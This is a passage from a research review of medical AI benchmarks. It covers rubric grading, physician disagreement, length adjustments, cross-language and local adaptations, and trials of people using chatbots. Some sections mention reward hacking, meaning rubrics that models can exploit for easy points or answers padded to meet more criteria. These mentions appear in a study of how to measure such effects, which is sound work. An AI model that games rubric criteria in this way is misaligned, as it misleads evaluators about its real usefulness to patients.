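By the same rule, 77% of the ideal answers are incomplete. Many of the criteria probably go beyond what a good answer needs, in which case models also lose completeness points for leaving out things they didn't need to include. Alternatively, the ideal answers may be poor, or GPT-4.1 may have graded them too strictly.

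MedExpert's labels come from clinicians, but the graders there had to write their own checklists. The study is therefore good evidence against holistic judging and against checklists that a model makes up. It is weaker evidence about HealthBench's grader, which only has to check criteria that physicians wrote. The three graders' scores also agreed much better when they had those criteria, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77. LiveMedBench is in between, because a language model writes its rubrics based on a physician's reply.

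### How often physicians disagree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which limits how well any grader can match them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Usually two physicians graded each pair, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 on these data and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

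The researchers then tried to explain why the verdicts varied. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance and differences between physicians for only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient graders don't explain the variation. Neither factor accounted for the other 81.8%.

That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, since some answers meet a criterion and others don't. A rough calculation from how often the physicians disagreed suggests that disagreement about the same answer makes up about 60% of the total variance.

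Neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of the disagreement among physicians. But the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked important facts as when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians disagreed most on the criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and least on those about hedging (19.2%). Scores for context awareness are therefore probably noisier than most, though noise alone would tend to hide a gap.

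Borgohain and Mariathas report that adding each criterion's theme and axis to their model left the unexplained variance almost unchanged. For axes, this result was almost inevitable, because each criterion has one axis and the model already accounted for the criterion. More usefully, they report that the criterion explains only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. The axis can't explain more than the criterion does, so disagreement must be common on every axis, although the rates could still differ by several percentage points.

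These data cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. Physicians may find it easier to agree on a specific criterion, such as whether an answer recommends fluids. The agreement of 0.89 between LiveMedBench's two physicians is consistent with this, but two physicians are too few to establish it.

### False statements that rubrics miss

A rubric can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written for HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, and had another model plant one error in each. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and drugs the patient shouldn't take. A grader then scored both versions of each answer against the same rubric.

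Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change in score. HealthBench did best, but its rubrics scored the original answer higher only slightly more often than chance, with an AUC of 0.599. HealthBench Professional's AUC was close to 0.5, probably in part because it had only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in the HealthBench sample. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high didn't change the score.

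The rubrics were better at catching errors that a physician would expect, such as recommending the wrong treatment or telling someone with an urgent problem to wait. Although the reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and cut-off values mattered, the rubrics were poor at catching them, because nobody can list every number that an answer might get wrong.

An accuracy criterion checks a fact that the rubric's author thought of, so a false statement about anything else usually doesn't lower the score. An answer that correctly names norovirus but gives ten times the safe dose of paracetamol could still get full marks for accuracy. Accuracy scores are therefore probably too high, which would make the gap between accuracy and completeness look larger than it is.

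How much rubrics overstate a model's accuracy depends on how often the model makes errors that the rubrics don't anticipate. The 1.6% inaccuracy rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5-thinking suggests that such errors are rare in strong models. But when Farrow and colleagues used a web search to check the claims in 380 pairs of HealthBench answers, it flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. They didn't verify those flags, so many may be false alarms. The same method found most of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed. A benchmark could use it alongside a rubric once it raises fewer false alarms.

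### Criteria that combine several requirements

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used language models to look for eight kinds of flaw in the 1,135 rubric criteria of HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 marked 65.4% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 29.6% as combining several requirements.

These percentages depend heavily on which model checks the rubrics. Across five models, the share of criteria marked as combining requirements ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of rubrics that a model could exploit for easy points ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The models agreed well on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on which criteria were flawed, with a kappa of 0.08 to 0.30. A majority of the five models still marked 55.9% of the criteria as rigid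 or misdirected, but no clinician checked the labels, so it isn't clear how many of these criteria are actually flawed.

The researchers' experiment with combined criteria is more convincing. They split each combined criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and regraded the same answers. For a 6-point criterion that lists three requirements, the effect of splitting it depends on its wording.

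| Wording | Requirements met | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one of the following" | 1 of 3 | 6 | 2 |
| "All of the following" | 2 of 3 | 0 | 4 |

As expected, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered the average score by 8 to 16 points in conversations that had them, depending on the model and grader, and splitting "all of" criteria raised it by 19 points in conversations that had those. The effects on the whole benchmark were smaller, because many conversations have no such criteria and the two effects partly cancel out. Splitting everything lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking under either of the two graders. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model, the only change was that two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader.

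On MentalHealthBench, a set of mental health conversations, splitting the criteria instead raised most scores slightly, by up to 1.8 points. More than half of the benchmark's "at least one" criteria are penalties, so an answer with one of the listed faults loses fewer points after the split.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing each requirement as a separate criterion. That seems right for lists of warning signs, where naming two out of three is better than naming none. It is less clearly right for "at least one" criteria, because one suitable helpline may be all the patient needs. The researchers accept that the physician may have intended the original wording, so the experiment shows how much a score depends on the scoring rule, but not which rule is better.

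"All of" criteria probably make completeness look worse than it is, because lists of things to mention mostly fall under that axis. But this effect is unlikely to explain much of the gap on LiveMedBench, where splitting the criteria changed scores by less than a point even in the affected cases. The LiveMedBench evidence is weaker, though. The benchmark has no standard wording for combined criteria, so the researchers used a program to find them, and two models that audited the splits accepted only 27% and 73% of them.

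### One physician's reply as the standard

Even with perfect grading, LiveMedBench would have a problem because it bases each rubric on one online discussion, and often there is more than one good reply.

Suppose someone asks about tension headaches, and the physician suggests ibuprofen, a regular bedtime and a headache diary. The rubric could then contain one criterion for each suggestion. A model might instead suggest paracetamol, regular screen breaks and a visit to the doctor if the headaches get worse. That advice is about as good but meets none of the criteria, so the completeness score would be misleading even if the grader applied the rubric correctly.

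LiveMedBench's quality checks don't prevent this, because they don't test whether an answer would be worse without the headache diary. The Validator agent can keep advice that the medical evidence doesn't mention, as long as it is standard and safe, so the diary could pass. It could also pass the physicians' review of the criteria, because it is correct and relevant.

This probably hurts completeness more than accuracy. Most patients have one correct diagnosis, and any competent physician's reply would lead to the same criterion for it, but physicians' advice varies much more. The high failure rate of HealthBench's ideal answers fits this explanation, and so does GPT-5-thinking's score of 95.7% on criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

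A direct test would be to have a second physician answer each LiveMedBench case and grade the replies against the existing rubric. If the second physician also failed about half of the completeness criteria, GPT-5.2's 49.6% would mostly reflect how much good answers differ from one another.

### Longer answers and the length adjustment

When a model has no access to the rubric, giving more advice can improve its chances of meeting the criteria. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents, reports that the system's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters and 0.68 when they were between 2,000 and 3,000. The shorter answers left out things that the criteria required. However, the two groups of answers were to different questions, so the difficulty of the questions may have contributed to the gap.

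*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers a better comparison by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Scores rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question and found that answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher.

Longer answers might score higher because they cover more of the rubric, or because graders give credit for length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports the first explanation. Among answers to the same question, length correlated with score at 0.60 to 0.74. But two models had almost the same average score (0.875 and 0.868), even though one wrote more than twice as much as the other. A grader with a rubric apparently doesn't reward padding, but it does reward every extra piece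 of advice the rubric lists, whether or not leaving it out would matter to the patient.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether answers met criteria that require something to be absent. Completeness criteria are mostly of the first kind, so a model that writes briefly will tend to score lower on completeness in particular.

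HealthBench Professional corrects for length with a simple formula, which OpenAI applies to each answer's score on a scale where 1 is full marks:

**adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)**

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the South Korean company NAVER, gives this formula. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 2.9 points out of 100, and a shorter answer gains points at the same rate. *MDIA* also gives this rate. For HealthBench Hard, the NAVER team used a higher rate of 7.8 points per 1,000 characters.

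The adjustment changes which model looks best. These are the team's results for four models answering without extended reasoning.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | Adjusted | HealthBench Professional | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

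On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B drops from first place to third after the adjustment. Its answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gains from the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol replaces Claude Opus 5 in first place after the adjustment.

The right rate is hard to determine because it depends on how much a patient or doctor loses by reading another paragraph. At the current rate, longer answers can still score higher. *MDIA* found that the penalty outweighed the gain only above 5,000 characters. Doctors probably write much less than models do, which would lower their completeness scores. The adjustment does little to offset this, since it adds only 3.5 points to an answer of 800 characters.

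### Which comparisons hold up

Overall rankings are fairly robust when models write answers of similar length and their scores differ by more than a few points. Splitting the criteria didn't change the order of Dixit and Hosseini's six models under either grader. Switching graders changed only the order of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B, which were less than 2 points apart. When answer lengths differ a lot, the order depends on how heavily the tester penalizes length, so both adjusted and unadjusted scores are worth checking.

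Absolute scores are much less informative. The length adjustment alone changed KMed-31B's score on HealthBench Hard by nearly 17 points, though its answers stayed the same. GPT-5.2's 39.2% on LiveMedBench therefore can't be read as the share of patients' needs that it meets.

Comparing two models on the same axis is safer, because both face the same criteria and the same grader. GPT-5.2 failed 49.6% of LiveMedBench's completeness criteria and Qwen3-14B failed 68.5%. Strict criteria can't easily explain the gap, but differences in answer length may account for some of it.

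A comparison between two axes for one model has no such protection. Unnoticed false statements raise accuracy scores, and criteria based on one physician's preferences lower completeness scores. Both make the gap between accuracy and completeness look wider than it is, while random grading mistakes make it look narrower. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say what the gap would be without them, but a good part of the 12-point gap on LiveMedBench could plausibly come from the rubric.

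Omissions are probably not just an effect of measurement, because clinicians also find them without a rubric, as they did in 34% of MedExpert's answers. Those answers came from older models, however, and the figure can't show whether omissions are a bigger problem than errors. OpenAI's panel of physicians also worked without the automated grader when they compared models' answers with other physicians' answers. That comparison can show which answer is more complete, but not whether either is more accurate than it is complete.

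Physicians could answer part of the question with fairly little work by regrading a few hundred LiveMedBench criteria from each axis. The researchers could then report how often the grader wrongly fails a criterion on each axis. If it wrongly failed one in five of the completeness criteria that answers had met, but hardly any of the accuracy criteria, grading errors alone would account for most of the gap.

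## Evidence from communities, local clinicians and users

Physicians who regrade answers can show whether a grader applies a rubric correctly, but not whether the rubric covers what patients need. To find that out, researchers have to involve the people who will read the answers, or clinicians who know how care works where those people live. Some teams have built benchmarks with users or adapted existing ones to a new country, and others have given chatbots to members of the public and recorded how they used them.

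### A benchmark written by its users

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a method for building benchmarks with the people who will use the chatbots. The team tried it on health questions in India. Its members came from Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few other opportunities.

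In mid-2025 the researchers interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran a chatbot. They asked the organisations what people want to know, how people phrase their questions, and what makes an answer good or bad. They used the replies to define eight topics, such as maternal health, chronic conditions and care for older relatives, plus a category for everything else.

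Karya then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They wrote 270 in each language, 810 in total. Many are about family as much as medicine. One writer says that the older women at home want babies breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it, and asks what to do. Another has dengue and has heard that papaya leaves help. A third has diabetes, dislikes tablets and wants to manage without them. An exam question about diabetes would more likely be about which drug to prescribe, so it wouldn't show how a model responds to someone who doesn't want one.

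The 15 writers were aged 19 to 36, all used AI chatbots regularly, and 14 had a university education, so they weren't a cross-section of India. The sample questions also influenced what they wrote. For example, one about snakebite led to several about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues acknowledge that invented questions tend to be less urgent than the ones people ask when something is wrong. They also had Karya's workers translate 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each language, but left these out of the tests, partly because many depended on earlier messages.

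Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B and the Indian model Sarvam-M answered the 810 questions under the same word limit, which reduced any advantage from writing more. 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater had to decide |
|---|---|
| Clarity and fluency | Is the language clear, correct and easy to understand? |
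| Helpfulness and relevance | Does the answer address the question and give useful information? |
| Accuracy | Does the information seem trustworthy and correct? |
| Completeness and conciseness | Is there enough detail without wordiness or repetition? |

The last dimension combines two qualities that can conflict, so a rating of "somewhat" could mean that the answer left something out or that it was too long. Raters also recorded a spoken explanation for each rating, which could show which problem they meant. Ratings varied more on this dimension than on any other.

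GPT-4o and Sarvam-M rated the same answers and gave nearly all of them close to full marks. The correlation between their ratings and people's was only about 0.13, compared with about 0.40 between the two models. For helpfulness, the correlation between Sarvam-M's ratings and people's was 0.02. According to Hamna and colleagues, people marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weak use of the language, problems that the models tended to miss.

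This correlation is low partly because a judge that says "yes" to almost everything leaves little variation for anyone else's ratings to match. Also, if two native speakers would often disagree about the same answer, no judge could match them both. So the result shows that these two models can't replace these raters, but it doesn't show that the raters were right.

Average scores hid much of the disagreement between human and model judges. Both put Llama last, but in pairwise comparisons people ranked Qwen3 above Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o ranked them the other way round. Sarvam-M, also acting as a judge, ranked Qwen3 above itself. An organisation choosing between the two best models would therefore get different advice depending on the judge.

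### What the raters couldn't judge

Hamna and colleagues chose not to write reference answers because good ones would take a lot of expert time and, they argue, many of the questions have no single right answer. The best response to the hospital's breastfeeding rule, for example, depends on why the doctors have it and how much say the mother has. The team says a fixed answer would bring back the institutional biases the project was meant to avoid.

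The drawback is that raters had nothing to check an answer against. They used general knowledge to judge only whether it seemed accurate, and told the researchers that even this was hard. They were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. A rater who grew up with papaya leaves as a dengue remedy might well accept an answer that endorsed them, and might reject a correct answer that contradicted their family. The researchers now want experts to judge accuracy and safety with a separate rubric.

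The rubric also leaves out some of what the organisations asked for. They said that a good response starts by asking for missing details, because users often leave them out of the first message. Leading models were weakest at this same skill on HealthBench Professional. But each Samiksha question gets only one reply, and none of the four dimensions rewards a model for asking.

The organisations also sometimes disagreed with one another. One favoured a reassuring, perhaps slightly optimistic answer that sends the user to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. They reported that community health workers tend to prefer short answers, whereas patients and caregivers like longer, more reassuring ones. How much an answer should contain seems to depend on the reader, so a single standard of completeness won't suit everyone.

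### Translating HealthBench into Japanese

Translating an existing benchmark is faster than building one from scratch. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to translate all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and then answer them in Japanese. They graded the answers against the original English rubrics. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 for its English answers in OpenAI's study.

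| Axis | English | Japanese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 | −0.125 |
| Instruction following | 0.631 | 0.395 | −0.236 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 | −0.068 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 | −0.064 |
| Context awareness | 0.381 | 0.343 | −0.038 |

(The paper's text gives a lower Japanese score for communication, 0.586.) The English column is useful on its own because it gives a general model's scores on all of HealthBench. Completeness and context awareness score more than 20 points below accuracy, and communication scores highest.

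In Japanese, accuracy fell less than communication and instruction following but slightly more than completeness. The researchers describe it as relatively stable, and suspect that the grader applied the English criteria too literally. In one case, the model advised someone with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes to get protein from foods such as fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The criterion listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, and the grader marked it as unmet. The grader also faulted the answer for not recommending more protein as a way to feel full, so the criterion's Western food examples explain only part of the failure.

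A Japanese open model, LLM-jp-3.1, scored far worse, at −0.062 overall and −0.223 for completeness. When a user with sickle cell anaemia who couldn't see a doctor asked about painkillers, the model suggested paracetamol and ibuprofen but gave no doses and didn't list danger signs such as chest pain and fever.

To see how much of HealthBench suits Japan, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the material, and no Japanese clinician checked the labels. Gemini labelled 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of what the paper calls "rubric criteria". The second figure apparently refers to whole rubrics, because the counts add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, while HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. A single foreign helpline could therefore be enough to mark ten or more criteria as needing changes, so the 39% doesn't show that most of HealthBench's criteria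 are unsuitable for Japan.

One of the criteria flagged as unsuitable for Japan may fit Japan as well as it fits the United States. A user with psoriasis can't afford to go back to the clinic, and the criterion checks whether the model distinguishes short unsupervised use of the strong steroid clobetasol from longer supervised use. Gemini labelled this inapplicable because clobetasol needs a prescription in Japan. It needs one in the United States too, so either the criterion was poor to begin with or it was written on the assumption that the user already had the drug.

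### Local clinicians rewrite the criteria

A year later, Hisada and colleagues had physicians do the adapting. For each of 79 conversations with lay users, GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and proposed changes. A specialist then accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The work was planned to take about an hour of physicians' time per conversation, compared with at least ten hours to write and review a ClinConsensus case. The specialists accepted 81% of the model's proposals for the criteria and rewrote 4% from scratch. The model was good at replacing names of drugs and services, but the physicians had to remove duplicates, split criteria and correct point values.

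Of the 1,022 criteria in the final version, 335 (about a third) differ from the translated version because of Japanese medicines, guidelines, insurance or services. This share may not hold for HealthBench as a whole, because the team chose conversations with varying needs for adaptation. The count also relies on two language models, which compared the translated and adapted versions and agreed on the reason for each of these changes.

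| Axis | Criteria | Adapted to Japan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 442 | 173 | 39% |
| Accuracy | 301 | 109 | 36% |
| Context awareness | 162 | 42 | 26% |
| Communication quality | 75 | 8 | 11% |
| Instruction following | 41 | 3 | 7% |

In this sample, local differences mostly fall under accuracy rather than context awareness. A drug's ingredients, the cut-off for high blood pressure and the right number to call are all facts that vary by country.

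One such fact, the emergency number, had a large effect on scores for a conversation about sudden chest pain. The original is in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency services, with their numbers. Those numbers won't reach an ambulance in Japan, where the number is 119. None of 54 answers from 18 models met this criterion in the translated rubric, but 48 met it in the adapted one. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 and not to drive, and mentioned Japan's medical advice line. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.84 under the adapted rubric, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed.

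The overall results changed much less. The average score of the 18 models rose from 0.424 to 0.451, and about nine in ten pairs of models kept the same order. A bad criterion can badly distort scores without affecting a ranking, because every model that gives the Japanese number loses the same 9 points.

The effect is clearer in the 44 conversations that were identical in both versions, where the team could grade the same answers twice. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of the unchanged ones, where only the grader's inconsistency could explain the changes. Not all of the difference is due to local practice, since the physicians also fixed mistakes in the original rubrics.

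The adapted version also gives a recent set of scores by axis.

| Axis | Average of 18 models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.717 | 0.754 | 0.684 |
| Communication quality | 0.577 | 0.664 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 0.505 | 0.694 | 0.654 |
| Completeness | 0.489 | 0.639 | 0.528 |
| Context awareness | 0.379 | 0.610 | 0.674 |

The average scores for accuracy and completeness are now nearly equal. Ten of the 18 models did better on completeness, but all five commercial models did better on accuracy. Context awareness was the weakest axis for 16 models, and its average didn't rise when the physicians adapted the criteria, so foreign standards probably don't explain that weakness. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception, scoring higher on context awareness than on accuracy or completeness.

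### The same questions in nine languages

Language and local practice are separate parts of community relevance, and *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests language. It has the same 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translation. Differences in scores between languages therefore can't come from harder questions. But a question sent to the US National Library of Medicine still reflects American concerns after translation into Zulu.

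Ten models answered the 400 open questions, and GPT-5.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including completeness. In English, 10% of answers averaged below 3, compared with 23% in Thai, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Nearly two-thirds of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed two languages.

The best models barely had this problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six languages with the most digital text and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. All eight open models, including the three built for medicine, did worse in the second group. An organisation that can afford only a small open model may therefore give Zulu speakers much worse answers than one would expect from the leading models' scores.

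Medical experts also rated 45 answers in each of three languages, which provides a rare human check on completeness.

| Expert rating out of 5 | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinical consensus | 4.33 | 4.82 | 4.12 |
| Completeness | 4.22 | 4.20 | 3.28 |

Completeness got the lowest of the five ratings in every language. The experts had a reference answer but no list of case-specific criteria, so one physician's preferred advice can't have lowered the rating, as it might on LiveMedBench. But completeness was only slightly lower in Chinese, and each language had only 15 questions and its own raters. A 4 for completeness also may not be as good as a 4 for agreement with consensus.

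GPT-5.5 gave lower scores than the experts did in Chinese and Japanese, and the gap for completeness in Japanese was 0.76 points. In Samiksha, the automated judges' scores were too high. Testers therefore can't correct an automated judge's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and need some local ratings for each language.

### When members of the public use the models

A patient's health depends on what the patient does after reading a model's answer, but a rubric grades only the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what patients do. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as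 the National Health Service's.

Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

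| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Even on their own, the models were much better at naming a condition than at choosing what to do. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because naming any one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct, while the action had to match exactly. But the gap also suggests that a correct diagnosis is not a reliable sign of good advice.

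In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, about 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the full scenario. Participants included one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models mentioned one, so the larger drop came after the models had given them relevant information.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users gave more details later in seven of the 16, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor would normally ask for the missing facts, since patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter.

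Users had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Some of the advice was also wrong or unusable. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Answers in perfect English can also fail on community relevance. In another conversation, a model gave a user in the UK part of a US phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency line.

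More complete answers wouldn't necessarily fix this. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on how urgently someone needs care, gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." The reply mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. The user's most useful next step is to answer the questions, but they come at the end, where a dizzy person may not get to them. Under an additive rubric, this reply could still earn many of the points for completeness. Shorter replies that ask one question at a time might serve the user better but would probably score worse.

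### Whether cheaper tests predict the results

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions could have predicted these failures. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores on them with the scenario scores of people using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely unrelated.

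Simulated patients were not a much better guide to how people would perform. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. It also behaved too consistently, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Its results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard, though with only ten scenarios per model, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The evidence for the difference in average scores is stronger.

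The experiment has other limits. It ran from August to October 2024 with three models that are now old. Newer models probably ask better questions, judging by GPT-6 Astra's 74% on that skill in HealthBench Professional. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients don't have to pick symptoms out of a written scenario and have much more reason to concentrate, but they may be frightened or in pain. The control group had access to good public health information, and a chatbot might compare better in a country without it.

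A later trial with trained users had much better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students were randomly assigned to work on cases with or without a language model. Those with a model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students know which findings to mention and can weigh up a list of possible diseases, so the result is consistent with the idea that the public's main obstacle is exchanging information with the model. It doesn't prove this, because the trials also used different cases.

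The designs of two other trials address the weaknesses of the UK study. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a completed trial with members of the public. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial record, participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine, and the researchers planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors. The trial could show whether the gap between models and their users also appears in another health system. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which real patients saw a specialist with or without using a chatbot first. Its main measures include the length of the consultation and how easily doctor and patient communicated. These matter to patients but don't directly show whether the chatbot's advice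 was right.

Few studies have examined what people actually do with health chatbots. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a September 2026 review, found that research on trust in symptom-checking chatbots relied largely on what people said they would do.

New products are still usually tested without users, and the results can depend on how testers put the question. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces the abstract of a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Given 60 cases written by clinicians, under 16 sets of conditions, the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, it advised getting checked within 24 to 48 hours. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests is partly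 responsible for the failures they record. The UK trial makes this plausible, because the same three models performed very differently on written cases than in conversations. In that trial, however, the results were worse in conversations, the more realistic format.

### Local or common standards

Without local standards, a benchmark can reward advice that people can't use. The translated chest-pain rubric gave no credit to 48 answers with the right Japanese emergency number, and nobody could have seen this from the average score. Local people also raise questions that distant experts are unlikely to think of. One example that Hamna and colleagues compiled from their interviews is how to avoid a gynaecologist who tells the patient's mother everything. If physicians in rich countries always decide what a good answer is, the benchmark will tend to reflect what they take for granted.

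Supporters of a common clinical standard can point out that popular health beliefs are sometimes dangerous, and that Samiksha's own raters found accuracy hard to judge. A common standard also makes comparison possible. *HealMed* could show how much worse the open models are in Zulu only because it used the same questions in every language. If each community set its own questions and pass mark, a model might score 80% in both English and Zulu and still serve Zulu speakers much worse.

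A common standard sometimes supports tradition over local professionals. The World Health Organization recommends starting breastfeeding within an hour of birth, so in the question about the hospital that prevents this, its guidance supports the older women at home, unless there is a medical reason to wait. A rubric based on that hospital's practice would have penalised a model for agreeing with the women.

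Separating the aim of a rubric from its details would resolve much of the dispute. "Tells the user to call an ambulance" can apply everywhere, but the phone number has to be local. The adapted Japanese rubrics roughly follow this approach by keeping the purpose of most HealthBench criteria and changing what no longer fits.

Scoring is hard when the best treatment isn't available. Suppose a model recommends the second-best drug because the local clinic doesn't stock the best one. A local standard would give this answer full marks, which is fair and useful to the patient. But if every benchmark did this, poor care could look as good as excellent care, and a health ministry comparing regions would miss the difference. A common standard would show the shortfall, but it would also reward recommending a drug the patient can't get. Reporting both scores seems better than choosing one, although it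 requires two rubrics for each such case.

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that combines local and clinical judgement. It was built for community health workers in Rajasthan, India, who get only three to four weeks of initial training. It answers from government guidelines and other documents that doctors have selected. If it can't find an answer there, it asks several local nurse-midwives and sends back the most common reply. Doctors must approve the new information before the chatbot can use it again. A mistake common among the nurse-midwives could therefore still reach the worker who asked, but the chatbot is less likely to repeat it to others.

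In a pilot, field workers from the partner organisation asked the system 374 questions and judged the replies themselves. They rated 273 as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as inaccurate. The system answered "I don't know" to the other 75, mostly because of errors in translation or transcription. For example, it translated "ASHA", the acronym of these health workers' English title, as "hope", its meaning in Hindi. Three of the nine inaccurate replies came from inconsistencies in the government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses.

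## What training experiments show about objectives

On LiveMedBench, models fail fewer accuracy criteria than completeness or context criteria, and Yan and colleagues concluded from this that current training optimises for factual correctness. The reasoning is that developers can check facts easily, so they reward models for getting them right, and models improve most at what they are rewarded for. This may well be true of some models.

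Error rates alone don't show why a model makes errors. A model might leave out warning signs because its developer rewarded only correct diagnoses, because the people who rated its answers during training preferred short ones, or because it learned from web pages that also leave them out. Any of these would produce the same low completeness score, and so would an unusually demanding rubric. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change the reward, keep the starting model and questions the same, and check which axes, such as accuracy or completeness, get better or worse.

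### Rewarding a correct answer

In reinforcement learning, a model answers practice questions, each answer gets a numerical score called a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer with higher rewards more likely. The reward is easiest to calculate when a program can check the answer against a key. Warner and colleagues did this in a trial run with a small model, Qwen3-4B, giving it one point for each multiple-choice question it answered correctly from the exam benchmark MedMCQA.

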